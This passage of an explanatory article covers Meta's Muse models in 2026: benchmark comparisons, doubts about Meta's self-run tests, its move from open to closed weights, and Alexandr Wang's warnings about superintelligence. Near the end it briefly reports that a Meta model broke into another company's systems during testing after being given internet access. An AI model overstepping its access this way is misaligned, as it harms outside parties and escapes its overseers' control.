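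Version 1.1 followed on 9 July. Meta said the model beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning, and some older OpenAI and Anthropic models in certain areas. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, noted that Meta had not compared it with those two companies' newest models. On one coding leaderboard, it still trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* placed it roughly in the second tier overall and described its low price as the main attraction.

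Meta's best result came on 2 September, when Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Intelligence Index. Only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). This independent result supports Wang's claim that day that the model was "very competitive".

But that score belonged to the "max" version, which uses the most computing power for reasoning. Only some of Meta's partners could use it, because Meta was still testing its safety. The amount of reasoning can make a very large difference to a model's score. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, later scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much.

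Meta's third place also reflected only one point in a busy week. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists its first results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day after Meta's result. Even so, Meta's rise from fourth in April to third in September was real progress, because the other companies had released better models in the meantime. The rise was also the best independent evidence for the Globes claim when the Journal's feature came out.

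### Muse Wonder

Meta released two stronger models on 12 October. Outside developers can build their own products on Muse Wonder through Meta's programming interface. Muse Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's coding agent.

Wonder Full had the best launch score. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that it scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra. A company that signed up for the interface after reading about that score would have got the other model.

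| Test | Who ran it | Meta's model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, at Wonder's launch | Artificial Analysis | 56 (Wonder Full) | 58 | 53 |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | Artificial Analysis | 44 (Wonder) | 58 | 57 |
| MemoryBench | Meta | 85.6 (Wonder) | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA, a test of knowledge work | Artificial Analysis | 68% (Wonder) | | 68% |

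In its announcement, Meta emphasised skills that a personal agent needs. "Active Memory" means carrying details from one conversation to another and recognising when they matter. "Active Focus" means continuing with a difficult job, trying another approach when one fails, and asking the user when necessary. Zuckerberg has said that Meta trains its models from start to finish to be good personal agents, so a general ranking may undervalue some of what Meta was trying to achieve.

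In *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), LeMagIT, a French site for business technology buyers, judged the models competitive on paper but not better than Opus 5.5. It expected their pricing and Meta's weak support for companies to hold them back.

### Doubts about Meta's figures

The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026) reports that MemoryBench is Meta's own test and that Meta's description of it does not give the number of questions. If the score is a percentage and there were 100 questions, Wonder's 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 would come from about four answers and could easily be luck. With 2,000 questions, the lead would come from about 82 answers and would probably not be luck.

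The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, tried to test Wonder, but its privacy settings blocked access to the model. It instead gave a 24-question memory test to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other models. All four got every question right, so the test was too easy to rank them and provides no evidence about Meta's claim.

As with the Muse team's table of behaviours, the company that wrote the test also trained the model, so it could have favoured the model without meaning to.

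Meta tried to address the more general suspicion that developers train models to do well on popular tests and little else. It compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Wonder Full on two groups of tasks, those its researchers had focused on late in training and those they had not. Wonder Full did better on the second group than its score on the first would predict, based on how Spark 1.3's scores on the two groups were related. Meta attributed this to Wonder Full's larger underlying model. The comparison is sensible, but Meta chose both groups of tasks, and the result shows only that Wonder Full generalises better than Meta's previous model.

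Version 5 of the index was a harder check, because 60 percent of it uses questions or answers that developers have not seen. Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50. Artificial Analysis did not give Wonder Full's overall score in its announcement, but if the ranking included the model, it scored at most 50. That would put it at least eight points behind Opus 5.5 and at least seven behind GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks earlier, Wonder Full had been two points behind Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

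This does not prove that Meta had tuned its models to the old tests. Science makes up a quarter of the new index, and GPT-6 Astra came first on both science tests, which probably explains much of its rise. The new tests also hurt other companies. The gap between the leader and the best model that a developer had released, or promised to release, for anyone to download widened from three points to 12. Wonder Full came first on one test, of questions about long PDF documents, though it fully passed only 33 percent of the tasks. Still, the new results suggest that its near-tie with Opus 5.5 depended heavily on which tests the index included.

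### Where Meta stood in late November

An independent score for the version developers can use came out on 9 November. Muse Wonder scored 44 points, 14 behind Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta had competed on price in July, but Wonder was expensive, at $6.95 for each task in the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 13 points more for $6.24, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 11 points more for $1.27.

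The same article was more positive about Muse Ember, Meta's new small model. Ember scored 36 at 14 cents a task, while Claude Haiku 5.5 cost 41 cents a task for the same score. On AutomationBench-AA, Ember matched Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra. Its main weakness is knowledge. It declined to answer 64 percent of the questions on one factual test, though it seldom made things up as a result. A cheap model that automates routine work well could be worth more to Meta than a few extra points at the top of the index, because nearly everyone uses Muse for free.

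Anthropic and OpenAI both moved further ahead that month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, the research group Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's score combines many benchmarks and uses a different scale. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

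Neither model appears in the Artificial Analysis comparisons with Meta, so the exact gap is unknown. But Wonder Full was already behind GPT-6 Astra, and Meta's next release was a small model instead of a stronger one, so Meta had almost certainly fallen further behind the leading models. At best, Meta shared third place among developers with Google. Judged by Muse Wonder, Meta was also two points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

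Meta was therefore closer to the leaders than it had been after Llama 4, but not as close as it looked in September. Wang deserves more of the credit for this progress than for Muse's popularity, because he was responsible for the models from the beginning. He says, however, that his researchers did the essential work.

### From open models to closed ones, and part of the way back

Anyone could download the weights (the numbers set during training) of Meta's Llama models. With the weights, people can run a model on their own computers, adapt it and keep using it whatever its maker later decides. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers and depend on the developer's prices and rules.

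Muse Spark was closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. At first Meta gave only selected partners access to the programming interface, which made the model more restricted than those its competitors sold, as Fortune (2026) noted. Developers who had built products on Llama worried that Meta was abandoning them. The public could use Muse Spark for free in the Meta AI app but could not build on it.

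The change suited Wang, who reportedly wanted to keep more of Meta's models proprietary. It also made commercial sense, because competitors can study an open model and build on it for free, and Meta cannot easily charge for something people can run themselves. Meta opened its first paid programming interface in July, with version 1.1.

Zuckerberg had promised in April that the Muse family would include open models. In his essay of 10 August, he argued that power over advanced AI should not be in the hands of a few companies or governments. He also defended distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which would help any company trying to catch up. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open AI was important, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that if everyone used models designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit.

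Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day. It has 30 billion of these internal numbers, also called parameters, and is small enough to run on a personal computer. Hugging Face (2026), a site where developers share models, reported that Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model with few conditions.

Meta released a much larger model on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it. If each parameter takes one byte, the model needs about 816 of their combined 1,024 gigabytes.

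The open-weights model is Muse Spark 1.2 from August, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta had since released 1.3 and both Wonder models, so it was not the company's newest. Its licence, the Muse Model License, is narrower than Glimmer's. It has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, but not all, use the model without paying.

The word "US" in Meta's title matters because the best open models are Chinese. Among models with public weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led version 5 of the index with 32 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

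By November, Meta's policy was to sell its best models and give away older or smaller ones. This gave developers much more than they had in April, but less than they had with Llama, when they could download Meta's best model.

Safety is another reason to hold back the strongest models, because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it, and said the model met the company's thresholds for the most severe risks.

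### Succession talk and superintelligence

Wang's standing at Meta has risen a good deal since the summer. The Financial Times, which reported complaints about his management in June, has also reported that people speak of him as a possible successor to Zuckerberg. For now the idea is hypothetical. Zuckerberg is 42 and controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can stay as long as he likes and will probably choose his successor. Wang would also have to show that he can run an advertising business and several social networks, which is very different from running a research lab.

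In November Wang publicly warned about superintelligence, the technology he is trying to build, and backed a ban on AI systems that build better ones. He also joined an argument about whether humans should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman defended keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

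These warnings are hard to reconcile with some of Meta's conduct. Wang told Axios in September that Meta had not needed to pause any work for safety reasons, although one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing, after a contractor gave it internet access. In August, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that wants to pause advanced AI development, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

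Wang may well be sincere. Someone can think superintelligence is dangerous and still want to build it, especially if they expect others to build it anyway. But a ban on self-improving AI would also help Meta commercially, because the companies with the best models would probably gain the most from using them to build the next ones.

The scope of such a ban would be hard to define. The Muse team improved its product partly by using AI agents to analyse conversations and create artificial ones. Regulators would have to distinguish this from a system that designs and trains its own successor, and many cases fall in between, such as an agent that writes most of the training code while a researcher approves each change.
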